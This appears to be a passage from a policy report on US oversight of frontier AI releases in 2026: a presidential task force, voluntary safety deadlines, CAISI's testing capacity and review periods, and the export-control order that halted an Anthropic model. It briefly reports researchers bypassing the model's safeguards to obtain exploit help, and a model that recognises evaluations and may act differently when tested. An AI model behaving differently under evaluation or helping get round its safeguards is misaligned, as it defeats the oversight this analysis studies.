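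Trump announced a task force to follow this up, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson, head of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, is a vice chair. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, named Clayton and Ferguson as its leaders. The other vice chairs are Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

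The Force took its first action after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, an incident a State Department spokesman described to Gold (2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Michael is to build a system for developers to report such problems.

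On 15 October the Force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the Force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk: hacking and attacks on critical infrastructure; biological threats and other uses of AI with both civilian and military potential; and "model control and accountability". The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

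The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the Force agreed on these:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models; engage an outside auditor; publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls; try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

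The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding".

A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, release a new model on 2 January and still meet its commitments. The company chooses the auditor, who reports to its board. An auditor with good access might well find weaknesses that CAISI would miss in a few weeks of testing a model, since the auditor examines the company's controls as well as the model's abilities. Officials would learn of those weaknesses only if the company or the auditor told them.

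### Whether a company could refuse

Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, wrote on 4 December in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the administration in effect already requires approval before release. No statute or published rule imposes such a requirement. The public evidence for one is what happened to two companies between April and July.

The GPT-5.6 release is the best evidence of the government's influence over releases that no legal order covers. Officials approved the first customers individually, the commerce secretary wanted the whole of government to be satisfied, and the general release came only after the administration had lifted its limits. On the day the GPT-5.6 preview opened, the government also gave Anthropic permission to offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. But Anthropic needed that permission because of the legally binding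 export control order, so this is weak evidence about releases without such an order. The objection to the first Mythos preview is even weaker evidence because of how it ended.

All of these models were unusually good at hacking, and all of these events came before the framework was finished. The events show that OpenAI waited a few weeks in the summer of 2026 for the government's consent to a full launch, though the White House described the arrangement differently. They do not establish that every frontier model since August has needed the same consent, and outsiders cannot check because the framework is secret.

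It is unclear whether OpenAI could have refused. Less than two weeks before the request to OpenAI became public, the Commerce Department had issued the Fable 5 order, which in effect forced Anthropic's models off the market. OpenAI's lawyers would have known that the department could send their company a similar letter. This gave OpenAI a reason to accept the informal request, since a formal order might have had worse terms.

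There is evidence that OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate. Axios' source said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. OpenAI also welcomed the June order as an important step. A developer may want officials to test its model because they know things about foreign hackers that it does not. It will also be glad to have consulted them if something later goes wrong.

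The government is also a large customer. In August 2026, a court in California ruled that a supply-chain risk designation against Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation the next month, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The dispute concerned military use of Claude, not a refusal to allow testing. Still, any developer could see what it might lose in a dispute with the administration, and how long a court challenge might take.

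Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on consent, and it has had trouble getting new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The British government has much less power over either company than the US government does, so the institute's difficulty fits the view that testing by consent works better when the government asking for it has other ways to apply pressure. The comparison is rough, because both companies are American and may have had security or diplomatic reasons to treat a foreign government differently.

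That pressure has practical advantages. Officials responded to GPT-5.6 within days, although Congress had passed no law on the subject and the framework was unfinished. The hold was short and ended without litigation. A statutory process might have taken longer and been harder to adapt to a model whose abilities had surprised people.

The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot tell whether a decision was made for security reasons or to favour or punish a company. In April the administration was fighting Anthropic in court while also seeking its model for federal agencies and opposing its plan to sell the model more widely. The administration's concern about computing capacity was partly about the government's own supply. If officials had opposed the expansion to punish the company, the public record might look much the same. With a written order, the government must name the law it relies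 on, and the company can challenge the order in court. OpenAI received only a request, which it could decline, but at an unknown risk.

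## Why government reviews lag behind releases

US officials had access to GPT-5.6 for about six weeks, through a month of previews and 13 days of restricted release. It was then OpenAI's flagship for 61 days, until GPT-6 Astra replaced it. If a review takes much longer than that, officials finish testing a model at about the time customers move to the next one.

### How long a flagship lasts

The table lists the most capable general-purpose models that the three developers released in 2026. Most of the dates come from DemandSphere's *Changelog* (2026), a log of model launches. The date for Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and the date for GPT-6.2 comes from Riley's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026).

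| Developer | Flagships and release dates | Days between releases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6 (5 February), Opus 4.7 (16 April), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 June), Fable 5.1 (1 September), Fable 5.2 (9 November) | 70, 42, 12, 84, 69 | 55.4 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 (5 March), GPT-5.5 (23 April), GPT-5.6 (9 July), GPT-6 Astra (8 September), GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November) | 49, 77, 61, 70 | 64.3 |
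| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 February), Gemini 4 Argon (30 September) | 223 | 223 |

The dates are for general release, except that Argon went first to vetted cyber defenders. Goldman (2026) called the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 "an extremely fast turnaround" in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*. Two of the five intervals between Anthropic's releases were shorter.

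Google's figure makes the company look slower than it was. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three target dates by mid-July, but Google kept improving its cheaper Flash models and released four in under four months. Gemini 4 Carbon then followed Argon within about six weeks.

### Fourteen days or ninety

Proposed review periods range from 14 to 90 days, with 45 in between. The June executive order allows up to 30 days. The next table divides each period by the average interval above, assuming that the review starts when the developer is otherwise ready to launch and that the next model arrives on schedule.

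| Review period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 25% | 22% | 6% |
| 30 days | 54% | 47% | 13% |
| 45 days | 81% | 70% | 20% |
| 90 days | 162% | 140% | 40% |

A 90-day review is longer than any of the nine intervals at Anthropic and OpenAI. If every model had to go through one, each would still be the flagship for its usual length of time, but the public would always be three months behind the developer. Officials would usually have two of a company's models under review at once.

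The argument for 14 days is that it places little burden on developers. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a commentary from May, objects that any compulsory test before release would slow American companies while their foreign competitors carried on. But in two weeks evaluators can do little more than run tests they already have. If they find something new, they have no time to design a test for it or to check whether the developer's fix works. Ninety days would give them time to do so, and to run experiments with human volunteers, which are slow to organise. It would also give defenders more time to patch the software flaws a model has found.

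A long review delays a release less when more of it overlaps with the developer's own testing. OpenAI kept testing GPT-5.6 while officials had it, so six weeks of government access delayed the launch by two weeks at most. A 45-day review that starts 30 days before the planned launch delays the launch by 15 days. The starting date therefore matters about as much as the length, and is probably easier for the government and the developer to agree on.

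New legislation takes longer than any of these reviews. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. At their 2026 pace, Anthropic would release about ten flagship models in that time and OpenAI eight or nine.

### How many teams the work would take

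The number of test teams an agency needs is roughly:

teams = developers × releases per year × weeks per evaluation ÷ working weeks per year

Five developers have agreements with CAISI. If each releases six flagship models a year, close to the pace of Anthropic and OpenAI, there will be 30 models to evaluate. If one team spends six weeks on each evaluation, about as long as officials had GPT-5.6, and works 46 weeks a year, the agency needs four teams (30 × 6 ÷ 46 = 3.9). Assuming eight people per team, that is 32 evaluators.

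The number of teams the agency would need depends heavily on what counts as a release. Anthropic launched 13 models between 5 February and 9 November, counting each Fable and Mythos pair as one. If each developer made 15 releases a year, the agency would need ten teams.

Releases also come in clusters. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all launched models between 1 and 3 September. If each model had needed a six-week review before release, four teams would have been busy from late July until the start of September. xAI's Grok 4.7 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came out on 21 and 22 September, so their reviews would have had to begin around 10 August. An agency with only four teams could not have started them until September and would have finished about three weeks late. To meet its deadlines, an agency needs spare teams for busy months, but legislators may see them as a waste of money the rest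 of the year.

CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the British budget at eight times CAISI's, but counts only the $10 million from Congress. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

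The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates the cost of the work the government has assigned to CAISI. Monitoring AI developments and running evaluations would cost $13.7 million, nearly all of CAISI's funding this year. Developing evaluations and standards would cost another $24.6 million, and all the assigned work would cost up to $84 million in total.

CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. That is about 20 a year if NIST counted from the first agreements in 2024, or more than 40 a year if it counted from June 2025, when the Commerce Department reorganised the centre. Both rates are roughly comparable to the 30 in the example. But the total includes tests of models already on the market, and NIST did not say how long each evaluation took. The same staff also assess Chinese models, and NIST lists reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 among the centre's 2026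 publications.

According to Transformer, CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

The centre's leadership has been unstable. In April the White House removed a new director after four days, and his successor resigned within months. By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, to report to the science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.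 The move might speed up decisions, but some critics worry that officials could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry, the Associated Press reported.

### Laws that take years to apply

More money for CAISI has to come through Congress. In June members of the House Science Committee tried to add funding to the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would give the centre a permanent legal basis. Transformer reported that a House rule stopped them because it barred the bill from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's $20 million ceiling. An earlier draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, but its sponsors had not introduced it.

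Congress could avoid some of this delay by writing a short statute and letting an agency set the thresholds and tests. But a US agency would still have to publish a draft of any binding rule, take comments and justify the result, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report.

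Khan also warns that developers could go years without facing either state AI laws or federal tests. A federal law could cancel the state laws on the day the president signs it, while the federal tests meant to replace them are still years away.

### Testing a model before it is finished

Officials usually get a model only after the launch date is set, when a serious finding is hardest to act on. They could instead test versions saved during training, which would give them months rather than weeks and let them prepare tests for the abilities they see developing.

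An unfinished model can be a poor guide to the final one. The Chinese developer Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains came from later stages of training. DemandSphere reports that, by Z.ai's figures, the score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3. An evaluator who had tested only the base would have missed the change. Early tests are still useful for planning, but officials would have to repeat the important ones on the version customers will get.

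Government secrecy can also limit access. Officials hold classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that would make their tests better than a company's. Khan notes that CAISI staff need clearances to receive this information, and other agencies need a way to send it to CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. Without these, a longer review would mostly repeat the company's own tests.

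Models also change after testing. Early testers of GPT-6.2 complained that it got stuck in loops and stopped before finishing tasks, but OpenAI believes some of them missed last-minute improvements (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*). These testers were product reviewers, but a government tester with the same early version would also have assessed a model that differed from the one released.

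Developers continue to make changes after launch. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2* page, Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology safeguards so that they blocked fewer harmless requests. A more accurate filter may do this without letting more dangerous requests through, but officials who had tested the original safeguards would have to test again to find out.

OpenAI has proposed thresholds for deciding when a new version needs another evaluation. A threshold spares officials from reviewing every minor update, but a developer could make ten small changes, each below the threshold, that together amount to a new model. Comparing each version with the last one officials tested, rather than with the version just before it, would catch most of these cases.

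An agency can instead review the developer's procedures: how it tests a model, who can stop a launch, and what it does when a safeguard fails. One such review covers many models and updates, which makes it attractive to an agency with four teams. Khan objects that under OpenAI's proposal, the company would choose and pay an annual auditor to check whether it had followed its own framework. There are also few qualified auditors. Good procedures can still miss a new kind of failure, as OpenAI's did with its model for long-running tasks, so this approach works better for routine updates than for a much more capable model.

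### Tests that no longer give an answer

A test is useful while some models pass and others fail. GPT-5.5 solved 35% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in April, and GPT-6 Astra solved 98% in September. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, so that test cannot show whether Astra's successor is more dangerous.

Evaluators have to keep writing harder tests, and official guidance on how to do so comes out slowly. NIST has published a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives a person attempting a task, and will take comments until 22 February 2027. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep up their 2026 pace, each will have replaced its current flagship model by then. Khan says there is no agreed way to measure some dangers, such as loss of human control over a model. Developers have much of the expertise needed to fill these gaps, but a company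 that helps write the test can influence what counts as dangerous.

A good test result is also less reassuring if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model recognised evaluations. When such a model refuses a harmful request in a test, officials cannot easily tell whether it would also refuse in ordinary use. Removing the safeguards, as developers often do for CAISI, does not solve this, because the uncertainty is about the model's own behaviour. Evaluators can make tests more like real work, but such tests take longer to build and run, and the next model may recognise them too.

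Evaluators can also watch the model doing real work, which in practice means working inside the company. Being there would also address another cause of delay, which is that a review tied to a model's release may begin months after staff start using it. They could see each model in use from the start and would not need a new agreement for each one.

The number of resident evaluators needed would depend on the number of companies, so more frequent releases would not require more of them. Placing six at each of five companies would take 30 people, about as many as in the four visiting teams described above.

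However, residents would depend on the company for access to systems and meetings, and might come to share its view of what is normal. Khan expects that any competent government evaluator would have to recruit from the AI companies, and that some staff would later go back. She recommends conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period before staff return. These would help, but they would also make it harder to hire people who already earn far more at the companies.

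### When the deadline passes

A deadline protects developers from an agency that never finishes. Its effect on safety depends on what happens if the agency misses it.

OpenAI's federal blueprint of June 2026 proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block the release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI ran out of time because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

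Khan calls this arrangement "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. She thinks disclosure before release, combined with liability for severe harm afterwards, is workable for most risks. The combination is weakest for catastrophes, because damages awarded after a biological attack cannot undo it. She also sees a legitimate reason for the design, since it prevents any single government office from censoring a release.

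She mainly criticizes the deadline, because the review would have the least effect when CAISI was busiest, such as when four companies launched in the same week. She suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission.

Suppose a developer submits a model on 1 March under a 45-day limit, which expires on 15 April. The table compares three rules, with an assumed extension of 21 days.

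| If the deadline passes | Review takes 60 days (to 30 April) | Review takes 80 days (to 20 May) |
|---|---|---|
| The developer may release | Release on 15 April, 15 days before the findings | Release on 15 April, 35 days before the findings |
| The model stays held | Release on 30 April at the earliest | Release on 20 May at the earliest |
| One 21-day extension | Release on 30 April at the earliest | Release on 6 May, 14 days before the findings |

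If a developer may release its model once the review deadline passes, it benefits from a slow review. It could slow the review by submitting several models together or delaying its answers to questions. A law can limit this by starting the review period only when officials have full access and pausing it while they wait for a reply.

If a model stays on hold until the agency finishes its review, a shortage of agency staff delays the developer's release, and officials have little reason to hurry. They could also block a release without saying that the model is dangerous, by never finishing the review. A right to ask a court for a decision would help, but flagship models come out about two months apart on average, so a court might well rule too late to matter.

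The extension works well for ordinary delays but badly for long ones. Unlike an open-ended hold, it lets the developer plan for the latest possible date. It is probably the best of the three options for an agency of CAISI's present size, as long as officials have a separate power to stop a model if they have already found something seriously wrong. OpenAI's proposal would not give them that power, so the developer would still decide what to do even if a review finished on time and found a grave danger.

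## Halting a model under export control law: Claude Fable 5

No US law sets out how officials can stop a dangerous AI model. When the Trump administration wanted Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, it issued an order under export control law, which exists mainly to keep sensitive goods and know-how from foreign adversaries. The order took effect within hours and stayed in force for 18 days. Lawyers disagreed about whether it was legal.

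### From launch to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. Anthropic had told officials the launch date several times and they had not objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. They had approved a list of 111 organisations for the earlier Mythos preview, but Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecoms company when officials asked. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing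 for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem during a call about something else with White House officials, who referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reported.

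On Friday officials pressed Anthropic to withdraw the model, but it did not. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He wrote that "until further notice" Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination or to any foreign person anywhere. He warned of civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. By about 10 pm Anthropic had switched off both models for every customer.

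### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

The letter left Americans free to use the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a French citizen in Boston counts as a foreign person unless she is a lawful permanent resident.

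It is unclear whether Commerce expected a total shutdown, but officials had asked for one earlier that day and failed to get it. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) suggests that switching off the models for everyone may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic. The company had good reason to be cautious, though, because it would have risked criminal penalties by guessing at its users' citizenship. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other developers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality.

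### The dispute over the danger

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and formerly the administration's "AI czar", gave the government's side in a post on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had got past the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. According to his post, reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the control "reluctantly" when he refused. Sacks denied that the control was connected to the Pentagon's dispute with the company. His account was second-hand, based on conversations with people inside and outside government. But Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that senior officials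 told Politico much the same, calling the control a last resort after hours of requests.

A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials called at 1 pm on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down because of a national security threat, which they did not describe. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass and that the flaws it had seen were minor.

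Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to act before ordering it to, and that the company argued instead of withdrawing the model. They disagree about how much time and information officials gave the company. A developer can hardly fix a flaw in 90 minutes if nobody has described it, although that is long enough to switch the model off.

The public evidence about the bypass favours Anthropic. The company says that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. But Anthropic chose both the tests and the reviewer. The tests also don't rule out part of the government's worry, that a more determined attacker might have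 gone beyond the simple flaws.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two ways to decide when a model needs controls. Officials can ask whether it adds materially to what adversaries can already do, or they can restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. Hoefer sees Anthropic's defence as an argument of the first kind. An administration official used similar reasoning in telling Axios that other models were not a threat because they did not surpass Mythos. But the official compared whole models, while Anthropic compared what the bypass had unlocked with what other models could do. If officials thought any gap in Fable 5's safeguards might give users access to all of Mythos's abilities, Anthropic's evidence would not have reassured them.

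The news outlet Semafor reported another possible motive, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That would have been a better reason for an export control than the bypass, but Semafor's sources were unnamed, and Anthropic said officials never raised the suspicion in their conversations about Fable 5.

### The legal mechanism

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president broad authority over exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The act has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations.

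BIS can add an item to a public list of controlled goods and technology, but it can act faster by privately sending a company an is-informed letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before publishing wider restrictions. The letter to Anthropic, by contrast, covered every foreign national.

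One of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited was a regulation on military intelligence, BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*. It lets the bureau require a licence where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia, Venezuela and a short list of other countries. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for that concern in the models' reported hacking abilities, but says that nobody had used these grounds before to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Commerce could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from anywhere under a false name. That is a reason for wide precautions, but a weak one for cutting off Anthropic's own British or Canadian engineers,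 whose identities the company knows.

The other ground was section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. It lets Commerce impose "interim controls", such as informing a person that an export needs a licence, which describes an is-informed letter well. However, the section applies these controls to technology that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include a period for public comment.

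S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He may be right about the military-intelligence rule, whose text has no such condition. His claim is harder to reconcile with section 4817. Congress attached the same condition to interim controls as to permanent ones, though Commerce could argue that an interim control would be useless if it had to wait for public comments.

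The order applied to people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, which covers releases of controlled technology or source code to foreign persons in the country. An engineering firm that shows controlled designs to a visiting German scientist may therefore need the same licence it would need to send them to Germany.

Anthropic could in principle have applied for licences, but it had little reason to expect approval, because BIS must review applications under the military-intelligence rule with a presumption of denial. The licence requirement is therefore close to a ban, even though it looks like a system of case-by-case decisions.

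### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Customers used Fable 5 by sending prompts to servers and receiving answers, and never had a copy of the model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes between a model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model. The examples below apply this distinction.

| What the order would control | Example | Whether it is an export |
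|---|---|---|
| Weights | A Brazilian engineer in Anthropic's California office copies the model | Probably, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Outputs | A customer in Seoul receives information needed to build a controlled item | Arguably, for that output |
| Access | A French student in Boston asks the model to correct an essay | Probably not, under BIS's earlier guidance |

The most natural way to apply export law to a model is to control its weights. The Biden administration issued a rule that covered weights, but Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. A control on weights would not have affected ordinary customers, because the weights stay on the company's servers. It would have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, and Rozenshtein points out that these might include people the company needed to fix the problem the government was worried about.

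The argument about outputs depends on the regulations' definition of "technology", which includes information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled product. An answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool could qualify. This theory would support an order to block certain kinds of answer. It gives little support to an order that also stops the model from correcting essays, unless Commerce can show that the filters fail so often that only a full ban would work. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, notes that the letter applied to the models themselves and did not specify any controlled items that their outputs could help to make.

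Access is the weakest of the three. BIS said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software on a server is not an export if the user does not receive the technology or source code. Mayer Brown says that companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June. According to the Harvard essay, BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a "release" if it reveals nothing about the technology.

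Commerce's best reply is that access may give away some of what the weights contain if a foreign laboratory trains its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has warned that Chinese developers do this. The Harvard essay compares the argument with the treatment of object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. The comparison is persuasive for users inside the United States. For users abroad, Commerce could rely on the general definition of an export as a transmission out of the country, but only the model's answers leave the country.

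Anthropic might also have invoked an exception for widely disseminated software, but that would have been awkward to combine with the argument that customers never receive the software.

Commerce also cannot use section 4817 to control anything described in section 1702(b), which contains the protection for "informational materials" in US sanctions law. Section 4817 incorporates this protection by reference, although the Harvard essay treats it as missing from the export regulations. If a model's answers count as informational materials, one of the two grounds for the order has a serious problem.

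In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to items that the export regulations already cover. Both Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown see the bill as a sign that existing law does not give BIS this power, although legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that an agency arguably has. If the bill became law, Commerce would have a much stronger basis for controlling access from abroad to a hosted model. It would still have to show that the model is an item subject to the regulations and that the risk justifies the breadth of the order.

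Of these commentators, Rozenshtein was the most sympathetic to the government, calling the legal framework "at least facially plausible". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The two views are compatible because Commerce probably could have restricted the weights, and perhaps some outputs, but it chose the broadest and least supported of the three controls.

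### Reasons, evidence and appeal

Lutnick's letter cited the laws he was using but did not explain why the models were dangerous. Anthropic later reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. Before the order, Anthropic had only the Friday phone calls and no formal hearing.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). They asked what technical evaluations Commerce had relied on, whether it had compared other models by the same standard, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access.

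Kessler's testimony in July answered a few of these questions. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that assessment was CAISI's job. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Evaluators could hold that view and still think the underlying model was too dangerous to release if its safeguards had any gap. But if CAISI made a written finding that supported a worldwide ban, publishing even a summary would have helped the government's case.

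Going to court would have been difficult because section 4821 of title 50 exempts decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge an agency's decision as arbitrary. A challenger has to argue instead that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

One customer, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The company argued that the government had exceeded its statutory authority and that the model and its outputs were protected informational materials. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which left little relief for the court to grant.

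### How Anthropic got the models back

Anthropic's technical staff travelled to Washington that weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. The talks stalled at first. By 26 June Lutnick had decided that safeguards were adequate for some users, and had lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access. Fable 5 stayed blocked, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

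Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes sense because officials knew who its users were, while Fable 5 was safe only if its safeguards worked against people officials didn't know.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, as Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reported, Anthropic agreed to:

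- detect and address security risks proactively;
- help develop standards for future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic said it had committed to giving officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with staff to help test them. It would also tell the government quickly about significant bypasses of those safeguards, provide computing power for joint research and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. The company was already doing some of this.

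Anthropic also trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers for dangerous content. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes the request to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says the technique had only exposed routine defensive work, so customers lost some useful help for little gain in security. The government got a fix for the specific problem it had raised, though no developer could have guaranteed that nobody would find another.

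The three terms that Stanciuc lists do not define a security risk or malicious activity, so it would be hard to show that Anthropic had broken them. The possibility of another letter gives them force. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. If officials used those tools against a company for declining to take part, they would have trouble explaining how the process was voluntary.

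### Other existing powers

Officials could try to use other powers against a model, but Congress designed each of them for something else. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law for directing industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without its usual restrictions. Because that threat was meant to force a company to provide a model, it would be a poor precedent for stopping one. Under 10 U.S.C. 3252 the Pentagon can designate a supplier a supply-chain risk. The company can lose government work as a result, but it can still sell to the public. When Hegseth used the designation against Anthropic, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that he had violated the statute, denied the company a fair process beforehand and retaliated against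 it. An appeals court upheld a parallel designation, but that one rests on another law. Officials could also try sanctions law, which the Treasury already uses to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But sanctions law protects informational materials, and the Treasury has no equivalent of the is-informed letter. A related emergency order on communications technology covers imports from foreign adversaries, not American exports.

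### What to copy and what to avoid

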